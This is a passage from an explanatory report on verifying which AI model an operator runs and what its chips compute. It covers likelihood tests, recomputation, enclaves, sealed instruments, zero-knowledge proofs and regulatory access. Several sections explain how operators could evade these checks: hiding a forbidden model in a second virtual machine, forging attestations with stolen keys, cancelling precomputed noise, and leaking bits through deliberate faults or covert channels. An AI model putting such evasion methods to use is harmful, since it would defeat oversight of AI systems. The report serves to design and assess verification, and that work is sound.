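The likelihood score can also show that an operator is serving the wrong model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Karvonen and colleagues, who developed the score at the same time, used it to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output, or about one answer. Model equality testing needs far more text.

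A single dangerous-looking token is weak evidence, since 3,000 honest answers of 500 tokens each would contain about 150 of them even at the 0.01% rate. But if errors in honest answers are independent, only about one honest answer in 50,000 would contain three or more such tokens. An answer from a substitute model should contain many, so a verifier could count the dangerous-looking tokens in each answer and ignore isolated ones.

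Outputs from commercial services may be harder to reproduce than those from a laboratory setup. When the researchers sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the answers split, continuing with different tokens, at about 5% of the points they passed through. With Llama-3.1 8B on the researchers' own equipment, they split at 0.2%. The verifier has to accept more than one token at every split.

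The method also assumes an honest operator with a compromised machine, and it relies on complete logs and seeds that nobody can manipulate. A dishonest operator could serve users a cheaper model and log the output the approved model would have produced. It could also try seeds until the approved model produced the answer the operator wanted. A customer can catch a false log by comparing it with the answer they received, but a regulator needs its own record of the data that left the building, and seeds that the operator can't choose.

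### Compact summaries of internal activations

TOPLOC, a 2025 method by Ong and colleagues, checks the model's internal calculations instead of its random choices. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the operator stores the positions and values of the largest activations in the final hidden layer, encoded as a polynomial to save space. The verifier later runs the recorded text through the declared model and checks that it produces the same activations.

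A matching summary shows that the activations correspond to the text, but it doesn't show that the declared model wrote the text. An operator could have a small model write the answer, then run it through the declared model and store the summary. This might save money, because prefill takes less compute than decoding. The seed test would catch this, since the declared model would have picked different tokens.

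The summaries could also reveal what users wrote. The polynomial saves space but doesn't encrypt them. Anyone with the model's last layer could use a summary of the final hidden state to narrow down the next token. For example, if a summary kept the 8 largest of 4,096 activations for one token, there would be about 2⁸¹ ways to choose which 8. The positions alone could then carry up to 81 bits, while identifying a token takes fewer than 18.

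TOPLOC summaries have enough room for the text, though that doesn't prove anyone could read it, and summaries that cover several tokens at once would hold less about each. But Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most tokens from another internal record, the choice of experts. An operator should therefore protect TOPLOC summaries as carefully as the conversations, unless tests show that nobody can reconstruct text from them. Positions that run up to 4,096 would also reveal the model's hidden dimension.

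### What the trusted machine has to hold

Recomputation requires more access than any method in earlier sections. The trusted machine must hold the full weights and real users' conversations. If the machine belongs to the verifier, the verifier already has a working copy of the model and could steal it without any analysis.

The check also exposes conversations that are never re-run. The verifier might re-run only 3,000, but the operator has to keep every conversation the verifier could still choose, even if a user wants it deleted. In Cankaya's design, an operator that can't produce a record matching a hash fails the check, so both sides would have to agree in advance on how long the operator keeps records and how it handles deletions.

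Even the hashes can leak a little information. As with the application hashes in *Penrose*, an outsider could recognise a short, predictable message such as "Yes" from its hash unless the operator adds secret random data before hashing. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes also shows how busy the service is.

The best protection is to limit what leaves the trusted machine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests letting only the verdict out, which is practical because a checking machine has far less to send than a public service. When the security team investigates an alarm, it could count each user's suspicious tokens under a temporary pseudonym instead of a name. The next section covers technology for isolating such a machine.

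A customer can avoid most of these problems by re-running only its own requests. If the model's weights are public, the customer can do this on its own computer without anyone having to share secrets. The customer learns nothing about the answers other people get, but it may not need to. The operator still has to disclose the seeds and the serving software, which commercial services don't always do.

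### A design for two rival states

A regulator and a company might agree on a neutral laboratory to run the trusted cluster, but two rival governments would probably not agree on which chips to use. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In his design, each side therefore uses computers that it trusts, and the computers check one another. The only parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect, such as optical splitters, which are fused glass fibres that copy a light signal.

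The verifier installs network taps on the cables that connect a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips to the outside world. Each tap computes hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator gets a copy of the hashes and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic to check that the tap sends nothing else. A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light pulses, so the operator's equipment resends the signal as new pulses at randomised times. The verifier gets a copy to confirm that the hashes haven't changed.

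The operator discloses none of the traffic at this stage. Weeks or months later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching traffic into an isolated cluster inside its own datacentre. The cluster contains three sets of computers, one each for the operator, the verifier and a third party. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes, re-runs the work and decides whether it followed the rules. The cluster releases a verdict only if all three agree. If nothing is wrong, the verdict can be as short as a list of the hashes that the verifier asked about. The delay lets the verifier examine old traffic with software that didn't exist when the operator might have been planning how to cheat.

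Re-running a large model takes fast GPUs, which are too complicated for either side to vouch for. Each side's small trusted computer therefore sends the GPU the inputs but withholds the recorded result and makes the comparison itself, so a compromised GPU can't fake a match. Withholding the result makes it harder to use the fast method of processing the recorded answer in one pass, because that method gives the GPU the answer. Cankaya's example compares internal activations instead.

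The design also aims to replay the work exactly, which would leave no tolerance for a cheat to exploit. The operator records the chip type, the weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. With this information, the cluster can add numbers in the original order, even on a different kind of chip.

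If the verdict is withheld when the computers disagree, a malicious computer can leak a little information by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya counts one bit per fault and proposes limiting the number of faults. The limit has to be stricter than that count implies, because the choice of which verdict to spoil also conveys information. Three deliberate faults among 3,000 verdicts could convey about 32 bits, and 33 faults could convey a 256-bit encryption key.

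The system as a whole is still a proposal, although some of its parts exist in other forms. The draft describes their state as follows:

| Part | Built | Still proposed or untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network taps | Commercial taps that copy traffic, used for example by a stock exchange | A tap that hashes traffic for two rivals and has survived attempts to break it |
| Filter for messages hidden in network traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A version with its logic fixed in hardware |
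| Exact replay | A proof of concept for Qwen3 4B, a small language model | A version fast enough for routine use |
| Isolated cluster | Related devices for nuclear inspections, and a prototype with a single trusted gatekeeper | The three-sided cluster, and a secure way to install and power it |
| Software that judges what the work was for | Demonstrations that use language models as inspectors | Evidence that it can withstand deliberate deception |
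| Shielding against radio and power-line signals | Specialised products for secure rooms, made in small numbers | Shielding cheap enough for whole datacentres |

The design suits serving models better than training them, because a large training run spreads over many groups of chips. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or read the much faster links inside it. Cankaya hasn't tested whether that is affordable, but hopes to keep the total cost of verification below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%.

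The shielding also doesn't have to be perfect to stop an operator from secretly training a large model on the monitored chips and moving it elsewhere. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold secret transmissions below a few thousand bits a second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, secretly sending out a 1 TB model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 57 tokens a second, enough for a hidden model to answer several people at once.

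## Enclaves, sealed instruments and zero-knowledge proofs

A machine that re-runs an operator's work has to hold the model's weights and the users' conversations, although the verifier only needs to know whether the check passed. To protect that data, engineers can isolate the work inside a processor, put the measuring equipment in a sealed box that the operator and the verifier have both examined, or replace the trusted machine with a mathematical proof.

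### Following one attested request

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the owner's. Early enclaves had room only for small, specially written programs. Newer Intel and AMD chips can isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and Nvidia's recent datacentre GPUs have a matching mode. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp and Google that already work this way.

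The protection begins with a measured boot. Code that the manufacturer built into the chip computes a hash of the next program before starting it. That program does the same for its successor, and so on up to the software that runs the model. Each hash goes into a protected register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software can extend the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. The final value, called the measurement, therefore depends on every program in the chain and on their order. A request to the service then takes five steps:

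1. The enclave collects a signed report from the GPU about the GPU's own software, and the two chips set up an encrypted link.
2. The enclave asks the model's developer for the key to the encrypted weights. The developer checks the measurement and sends the key only if it is right.
3. The user's app sends the enclave a fresh random number. The chip returns an attestation containing that number, the measurement and the enclave's public key. It signs all this with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
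4. The app checks the signature and looks up the measurement in a public list of approved software. It then encrypts the prompt so that only this enclave can read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and signs the answer.

To confirm that the answer comes from an audited model, the user needs two more hashes. The auditor publishes a hash of the weights it tested, and the enclave includes a hash of its loaded weights in its signed report. If the hashes match, the audit's results apply to the model that is replying. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop account published by the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out this use as commercially valuable and feasible with current methods.

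A match guarantees only what the measurement covers. If a setting left out of the measurement can switch off the safety filter, the operator can disable the filter without changing the hash. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found many weaknesses like this when it audited WhatsApp's design. The measurement also means little unless someone can confirm which source code produced the program. The best evidence is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published code and get an identical file.

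### What enclaves cost and what they allow

Enclaves usually slow a model down only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. In most of their tests with Llama 2 models, enclaves on Intel processors reduced throughput by under 10% and increased delay by under 20%, but the overhead was 12–24% when the work was spread over two processors.

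There is less evidence about enclaves for large models, which need many GPUs. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot evaluation, inside an enclave, of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model that fitted on one GPU. The pilot's report estimated the computing overhead at below 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements, and attributed most of the expense to legal agreements and code review. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so it would have given little assurance to an outsider who distrusted Google.

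Cai and colleagues favoured enclaves after finding that text-only tests fail against a determined provider. Enclave checks don't rely on a model's behaviour to identify a substitute, so a small change such as 8-bit quantisation is as easy to detect as a completely different model. Enclaves can also benefit the operator. Anthropic says its two main reasons for adopting them are to protect its weights and its users' data.

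Gloria Z argues that the same technology could let regulators monitor AI services without reading anyone's conversations. The attested software could pass every prompt through a safety classifier, check permissions and log the computing resources used. An auditor would examine the code and the attestations but not the prompts. An enclave could also host the recomputation described in the previous section.

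However, an attestation covers only one virtual machine. The operator can run a forbidden model in a second one on the same hardware, and neither machine can access the other's contents. Gloria Z calculates how much computation this could hide in a datacentre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. Diverting 1% of the capacity gives 10¹⁷ operations a second, which adds up to 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. That total is the stricter threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

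### Attacks from outside the processor

An enclave's data leaves the processor to reach main memory, so the processor encrypts it on the way out. Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, target this step. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both require the attacker to insert a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

The attacks work because the encryption is deterministic. As long as the encryption key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address produces the same encrypted text. Suppose a program stores one of two values at an address, depending on one bit of a secret key. The attacker can't read the value but can see whether it has changed since the last write, which may be enough to work out the bit. TEE.fail records such repetitions. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses refer to the same physical location and uses the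 overlap to extract secrets.

TEE.fail's most serious result was the theft of a key that Intel's chips use to certify their attestation keys, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports. Whoever has that key can sign a false attestation for any software, even with no enclave running. An operator could serve a forbidden model, and every user's app would confirm that it was the approved one.

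*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how to attack an older AMD server processor without an interposer. The researchers used one flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor and another to read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation key. A manufacturer can sometimes fix flaws like these, but any key already copied stays compromised.

Intel and AMD both say these products are not designed to stop physical attacks on memory. That is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, since the company can lock the server room. It is a serious gap when the operator is the suspect, because the operator owns the room and can open the server at leisure. A hardware fix is not close. *TEE Anchor* notes that an older Intel design resisted this type of attack by varying the encryption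 at every write, but Intel dropped it partly because it was slow.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that Nvidia's confidential mode controls which software may read the GPU's memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights at every use would slow the model too much. An attacker who probed the memory directly, or got around the GPU's built-in software, could therefore read the weights. Probing the memory should be harder than fitting an interposer, since the memory sits in the same package as the GPU and has no slot. As a partial defence, Jain and colleagues scatter the weights across the memory so that a copy is hard to reassemble. They aim to make theft harder and don't claim to keep the weights secret.

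### Shielding only part of the work

Many GPUs have no confidential mode, so some designs keep only the sensitive steps in a processor's enclave and send the large multiplications to an unprotected GPU. To hide the data *a*, the enclave adds random noise *m*. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W*, and the enclave subtracts the effect of the noise:

(a + m) × W − m × W = a × W

Computing m × W for new noise takes as much work as the multiplication that the enclave wanted to avoid. Designers therefore prepare a few noise vectors in advance, store their effects and mix them in new proportions each time:

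m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this shortcut breaks the protection. Every possible mixture lies in a space with only *K* dimensions, so an attacker who watches enough traffic can find that space and cancel the noise. Against a design that scrambles the order of the weights, the attack took about six minutes to recover the secrets of one layer of Llama-3 8B.

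Some designs use the same shortcut to check that the GPU computes correctly. The enclave mixes test vectors with known answers into the real data, and it builds each test from ten stored ones. A cheating operator can identify the recurring ten-dimensional space, answer the tests correctly and alter everything else. Both attacks work even if the enclave is perfect, as long as the attacker controls everything outside it.

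In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), Chen, Zeng and colleagues avoid the secrecy problem by leaving the model and the prompts exposed to the GPU. Their enclave only checks the GPU's arithmetic, partly with Freivalds' algorithm. For 6,000-token prompts, their system produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as an earlier design of this type. It suits customers who worry about wrong answers and operators who trust the GPU's owner with their model weights.

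### What nuclear inspectors put in a sealed box

Arms control researchers faced a similar problem long before anyone wanted to inspect GPUs. A country that dismantles a nuclear warhead has to show inspectors that the warhead is genuine, but radiation measurements of a warhead reveal how to build one. The researchers developed information barriers to solve this problem. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes one that shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

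The box can apply two kinds of test. An attribute check tests whether the object has certain agreed properties, such as containing more than a stated mass of plutonium. The inspector needs no genuine warhead for comparison, but the owner can try to pass with a fake that has all the listed properties. A template check compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as real, so a fake has to match that warhead in everything the instrument measures.

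The inspector must then be sure that the template is real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests that inspectors visit a missile base unannounced and pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile. A country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes.

Both checks depend on a box that neither side has reason to trust. The owner fears that it stores the measurements or secretly transmits them, while the inspector fears that it shows "pass" regardless of what it measures. Either side could reassure itself by building the box, but the other side would then trust it even less. Opening the box after a measurement would reassure the inspector but might expose the secrets it recorded.

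Physicists have tried to avoid this problem by keeping the secret out of the electronics. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, showed that it is feasible to encrypt the measurement physically. In one version, the owner puts a foil of secret composition in the beam with the warhead, so the detector measures only their combined effect. If a candidate and the template give the same reading with the same foil, they probably match. The inspector can't tell how much of the reading comes from the warhead, although the total still sets an upper limit on the warhead's share. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes recording even less, only neutron counts at and away from selected energies.

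### A power probe that reports only verdicts

A sealed power probe would contain a current sensor, a filter, a digitiser and a small computer, and would output only a verdict. The classifiers that recognise weight updates amount to attribute checks, while Kimpson's comparison with declared work is a template check. A small amount of training in the reference recordings can prevent Kimpson's detector from recognising training later, so a false template is as dangerous here as in warhead inspections. Inspectors can get a genuine warhead template from a missile base, but there is no obvious equivalent for GPUs, because an operator doesn't depend on any particular GPU running only declared work.

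The secret foil doesn't transfer easily to GPUs either. A warhead stays the same during a measurement, so one foil can cover both the warhead and the template. A GPU's current changes constantly, so an electrical load that disguised it would have to vary too. An operator that controlled such a load could also use it to hide the signs of training. A fixed electronic filter is safer because both sides can test it in advance.

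Random selection could help the operator trust the box. Suppose the verifier supplies 20 boxes that should be identical. The operator picks one at random to use and takes the other 19 apart. If the verifier has put a transmitter in one of them, the operator has a 95% chance of finding it. This method fails if the verifier has hidden the same subtle flaw in all 20, so the design must be simple enough to inspect completely. A box that can run only a short list of comparisons is a better candidate than one with a modern processor.

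The operator could tamper with the chosen box after installing it, so the verifier needs to be able to test it at unannounced times. The verifier could feed the sensor a current that fluctuates as it would during real training and check whether the alarm goes off. The box should also release its verdicts on a fixed schedule, because variations in timing could carry a hidden message.

### How verdicts add up

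Even a sealed instrument that answers correctly can reveal secrets if the verifier is allowed to choose the questions, because *n* yes-or-no answers can disclose *n* bits, enough to identify one of 2ⁿ possibilities. For example, a verifier could find any whole number from 0 to 65,535 in 16 answers by halving the range with each question.

A fixed question reveals much less, since the verifier can usually predict the answer. If a fraction *p* of the verdicts are alarms, each verdict conveys on average at most

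H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. With one alarm in 1,000 verdicts, H is about 0.011 bits. A box that reported once a minute for a year would release 525,600 verdicts but at most about 6,000 bits of information, roughly the content of a page of short sentences.

A verifier who can change a sealed instrument's reference recordings can change what it tests. The verifier could load the patterns of known models one after another and would soon find out which of them the operator was running, even if each answer was only "consistent" or "not consistent". An enclave whose software the verifier can update has the same weakness. Both sides would need to agree on the question, the reference and the number of answers before the device began work.

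### Sealing the chip itself

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would extend the sealed box to the whole AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data between the chip and the outside world would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it, sign statements about it or enforce agreed rules. Ideally, this processor would use a published design that anyone could inspect.

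A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) could close the gap that a second virtual machine leaves in an enclave scheme, since its guarantee processor would monitor all the work on the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual and lists counting operations, limiting the size of datasets and checking a model's architecture among their possible uses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study for the UK research agency ARIA, considers both new chips with the feature built in and additions to existing chips.

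A flexHEG would have access to everything on the chip, so a backdoor in it would be worse than one in a power probe. The enclosure would also have to withstand tampering by an owner with plenty of time and money. Inspectors would still have to find any chips that had no enclosure.

### From commitment to proof

A zero-knowledge proof needs neither a trusted chip nor a trusted box. It works in four stages.

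The operator publishes a **commitment**, a short code computed from the weights that binds the operator to them, as a hash would. The operator can later prove individual facts about the committed weights without revealing them.

**Circuit.** The operator rewrites the model as a long list of equations, known as a circuit, which hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. The equations use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Matrix multiplication fits this format well. For other functions, the operator publishes a table of valid inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used appears there.

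To produce a proof, the operator runs the model, keeps every intermediate value and shows that the values satisfy the model's equations. Many systems use sumcheck, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. For example, the operator might claim that the values of *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy* add up to 11 over the four combinations in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

- The operator adds up over *y* only and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
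- The verifier picks a random *x*, say 4, for which the formula gives 30. The operator sends g(4, y), which is 9 + 12y. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 9 and 21, which add up to 30.
- The verifier picks a random *y*, say 2, for which the formula gives 33. It uses the commitment to confirm that g(4, 2) is 33.

An operator that claimed 12 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random *x* almost certainly exposes the difference or forces another false formula in the next round. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. In practice, the operator derives the "random" numbers by hashing the proof so far, which turns the exchange into a single file.

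The verifier checks by running a short program on the file, the prompt, the answer and the commitment. This doesn't require the weights or a GPU.

The formulas in a proof of this type contain information about the model's weights and activations. A zero-knowledge system hides that information by adding random masks that cancel out in the checks. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) leaves out the masks and warns that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose a closed model's weights. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

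### How long proofs take

Producing the proof takes the most computing resources. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that GPUs are built for short, approximate numbers, whereas proofs use exact and often much longer ones. The operator also has to account for every intermediate value. These values take up about 2.9 TB for one step of low-rank adaptation on a model with 7 billion weights.

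Proving times have fallen quickly all the same. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proves that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

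| System | Model | Weights | Tokens processed and proved per second | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | About 1.5 | Server processor |
| zkLLM | Not specified | 13 billion | 2.6 | One A100 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 | One H100 |
| Sable, without zero knowledge | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 0.02 | Not specified |
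| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | About 110 | One H100 |

(The speeds include the tokens of the prompt. The systems differ in security level, prompt length and what they prove, so the table shows orders of magnitude only. Attestable's figure comes from the company itself, which has not published its code.)

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software, and 94 times at the heaviest load. It also reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. The speed in the table also depends on proving 24 requests together. According to *Maverick* (2026), a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds.

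*Maverick*, a checking method unrelated to the Llama model of that name, uses no proofs. For Llama 4, the user's computer stores 1.2 GB of data condensed from about 400 GB of weights and checks the server's multiplications against it. It also stores a 2.1 GB table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The server does no extra work. Preparing the condensed data requires the weights, so the method seems best suited to public models.

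Proving that training followed the declared procedure is still much harder. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs two to four minutes to prove each step of low-rank adaptation on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Another system leaves out the training history and proves only how well the finished model performs on data that an auditor chooses. This proof took 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion weights.

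### What a proof covers and what it hides

FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, because the verifier has to know which equations the proof is about. Infobae adds that the time it takes to generate a proof might also reveal something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of scope for this version. The masks can be used only a limited number of times, so one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in groups of 24, Solberg reports. The operator then has to make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes.

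Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, wants to extend the secrecy to hidden instructions and reasoning, and to prove answers from ordinary serving software. Song also leaves hiding the architecture to later work. The timed results so far include a model with 0.6 billion weights.

A proof also covers less than a user might assume. By default, FlashProve proves only that one token is the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling or detects when the operator has cut a reply short. Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops and how the software used its random seed. More generally, a valid proof about committed weights does not necessarily show that the operator is using those weights for the useful work.

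The proved model also differs slightly from the one that companies normally serve. Proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, so FlashProve uses an integer version of the model. Solberg reports that the integer version's top choice of token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one collection of text and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model at every token. An honest operator that wants to pass the strict check must therefore serve the integer version.

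The integer version of a model may be slightly worse than the original. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The loss on practical tasks may be small, since the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of school maths problems.

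As with recomputation, the verifier could pick a random sample of replies for the operator to prove. At FlashProve's speed, proving a sample of 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 less than eight hours. However, a substitute that closely resembles the declared model might pass under the looser setting.

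## Choosing a check for three situations

The methods differ in what they can establish, what they expose and whose honesty they depend on. A paying customer, a regulator and a rival state also have different access rights, so a method that suits one may be unavailable to another.

| Method | Question answered | Exposure of weights | Exposure of training data | Exposure of users | Whom each side must trust | Overhead | Maturity |
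| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip telemetry | Is this GPU training? | Model size | None shown | Total load | Verifier: the server's owner | Negligible | Tested on nine GPU types, without protection against forgery |
| Timed tests | Is an "idle" GPU's memory really free? | Rough model size | None | Total load | Operator: the test program. Verifier: that no other chip answers | Most of the memory, or extra power and lost speed | Laboratory |
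| Current sensor on each chip | Is this GPU training, or doing undeclared work? | Perhaps the architecture | None shown | Possibly text, if few people are using the GPU | Operator: the instrument. Verifier: the reference recordings | One sensor per chip | Laboratory, one chip per study |
| Building power meter | Is a large training run under way? | None | None | Total load | Verifier: that no battery hides the signal | One meter | Simulation |
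| Text queries | Is this the named model? | Negligible | Negligible | None | Verifier: the reference answers | Cents to dollars per audit | In use |
| Log-probabilities | Has the model changed? | The last layer, if the API is too permissive | None shown | None, if the verifier writes the prompts | Verifier: the reference readings | Under $2 a year | In use where APIs allow it |
| Recomputation | Did the declared model or training run produce this result? | Complete | Complete, for training | Sampled conversations, plus a stored log | Both: the checking machine. Verifier: the records | Repeating a sample of the work | Prototypes |
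| Enclave | Which software and weights are loaded? | None, unless an attack succeeds | None, with the same proviso | None, with the same proviso | Both: the chipmaker. Verifier: whoever controls the server room | 4–8% on an H100 | Commercial, but open to physical attack |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Did the committed weights produce this answer? | Architecture only | None | The conversations checked | Neither side: only the cryptography and its code | About 72 times the GPU time | Research prototype |

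(The exposure columns assume that the verifier holds the raw records. A sealed instrument that releases only verdicts would expose much less, but both sides would have to trust the instrument.)

### A customer who can only send prompts

A customer has no right to see a provider's machines, logs or weights. That leaves text queries, log-probabilities if the service returns them, and any attestation or proof the provider chooses to offer.

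This is often enough, because a customer can act on weak evidence by switching providers. If Bruckner's random-number test wrongly flags an honest reseller, for example, a customer who leaves loses only the time and money it takes to switch.

For continuous monitoring, the cheapest option is to record the log-probabilities of a single token every hour. If they shift, the customer can pay for a fuller comparison with a reference. Before complaining publicly, the customer should check the result with a test that fails for different reasons, such as one based on the model's choice of tools.

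These tests can still miss small or partial substitutions, and they can't show that a developer is honest about its own service. A hospital that may use only an approved model needs stronger evidence. Before signing the contract, it could require attestation that includes the approved weights and safety settings in the measurement.

### A regulator and its intermediaries

A regulator can ask to see more, because the law can punish officials and contractors who leak what they see. It may not have to do the checking itself. Heim, Fist and colleagues propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check their customers for money laundering.

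Cloud companies already know how many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long. Many also record power use and network traffic. They normally can't read the customer's code or data, and most of the proposal doesn't require them to.

Billing records alone can clear most customers. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days could perform only 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, even if every chip ran at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so this customer could not have reached the threshold in that month. A customer with 10,000 chips could have, and only in such a case would the cloud company need to examine power and network patterns.

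Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. For example, if 10 of 1,000 large jobs were unreported training runs, a classifier with a 5% error rate for both kinds of job would correctly flag 9 or 10 of them and wrongly flag about 50 others. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare their work, following up uncertain cases and reporting to the government only on reasonable suspicion. The cloud company would then resolve most false alarms itself, and the government would never learn about those customers.

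A customer could evade this by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. To catch it, the companies would have to share customer information, which would create a new privacy problem and possibly an antitrust one. The proposal is weakest for some of the largest developers, where oversight matters most, because they own their datacentres or have close financial ties to the companies that do. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

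Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models. Article 91 lets it demand documents. If those are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

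Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. This gives operators an argument for the least revealing check that will work. If the Commission can tell from a few log-probabilities whether a model has changed, it would find it hard to justify asking for a copy of the weights.

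A legal duty gives an operator a remedy after a leak, but it can't retrieve stolen weights. When the Commission needs recomputation, it could run the check on an isolated machine in the operator's building and take away only the result.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies still largely control what outsiders see.

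According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an agreement with Anthropic gives six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. These limits protect users well, but they would make it hard for METR to re-run customers' conversations and confirm which model produced the answers.

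Much of the bargaining has been over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies sought significant control over this and feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that information a company considers a trade secret can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

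Under the agreement that followed, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the hidden material. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, the reviewers tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, so readers can tell which parts they have to take on trust.

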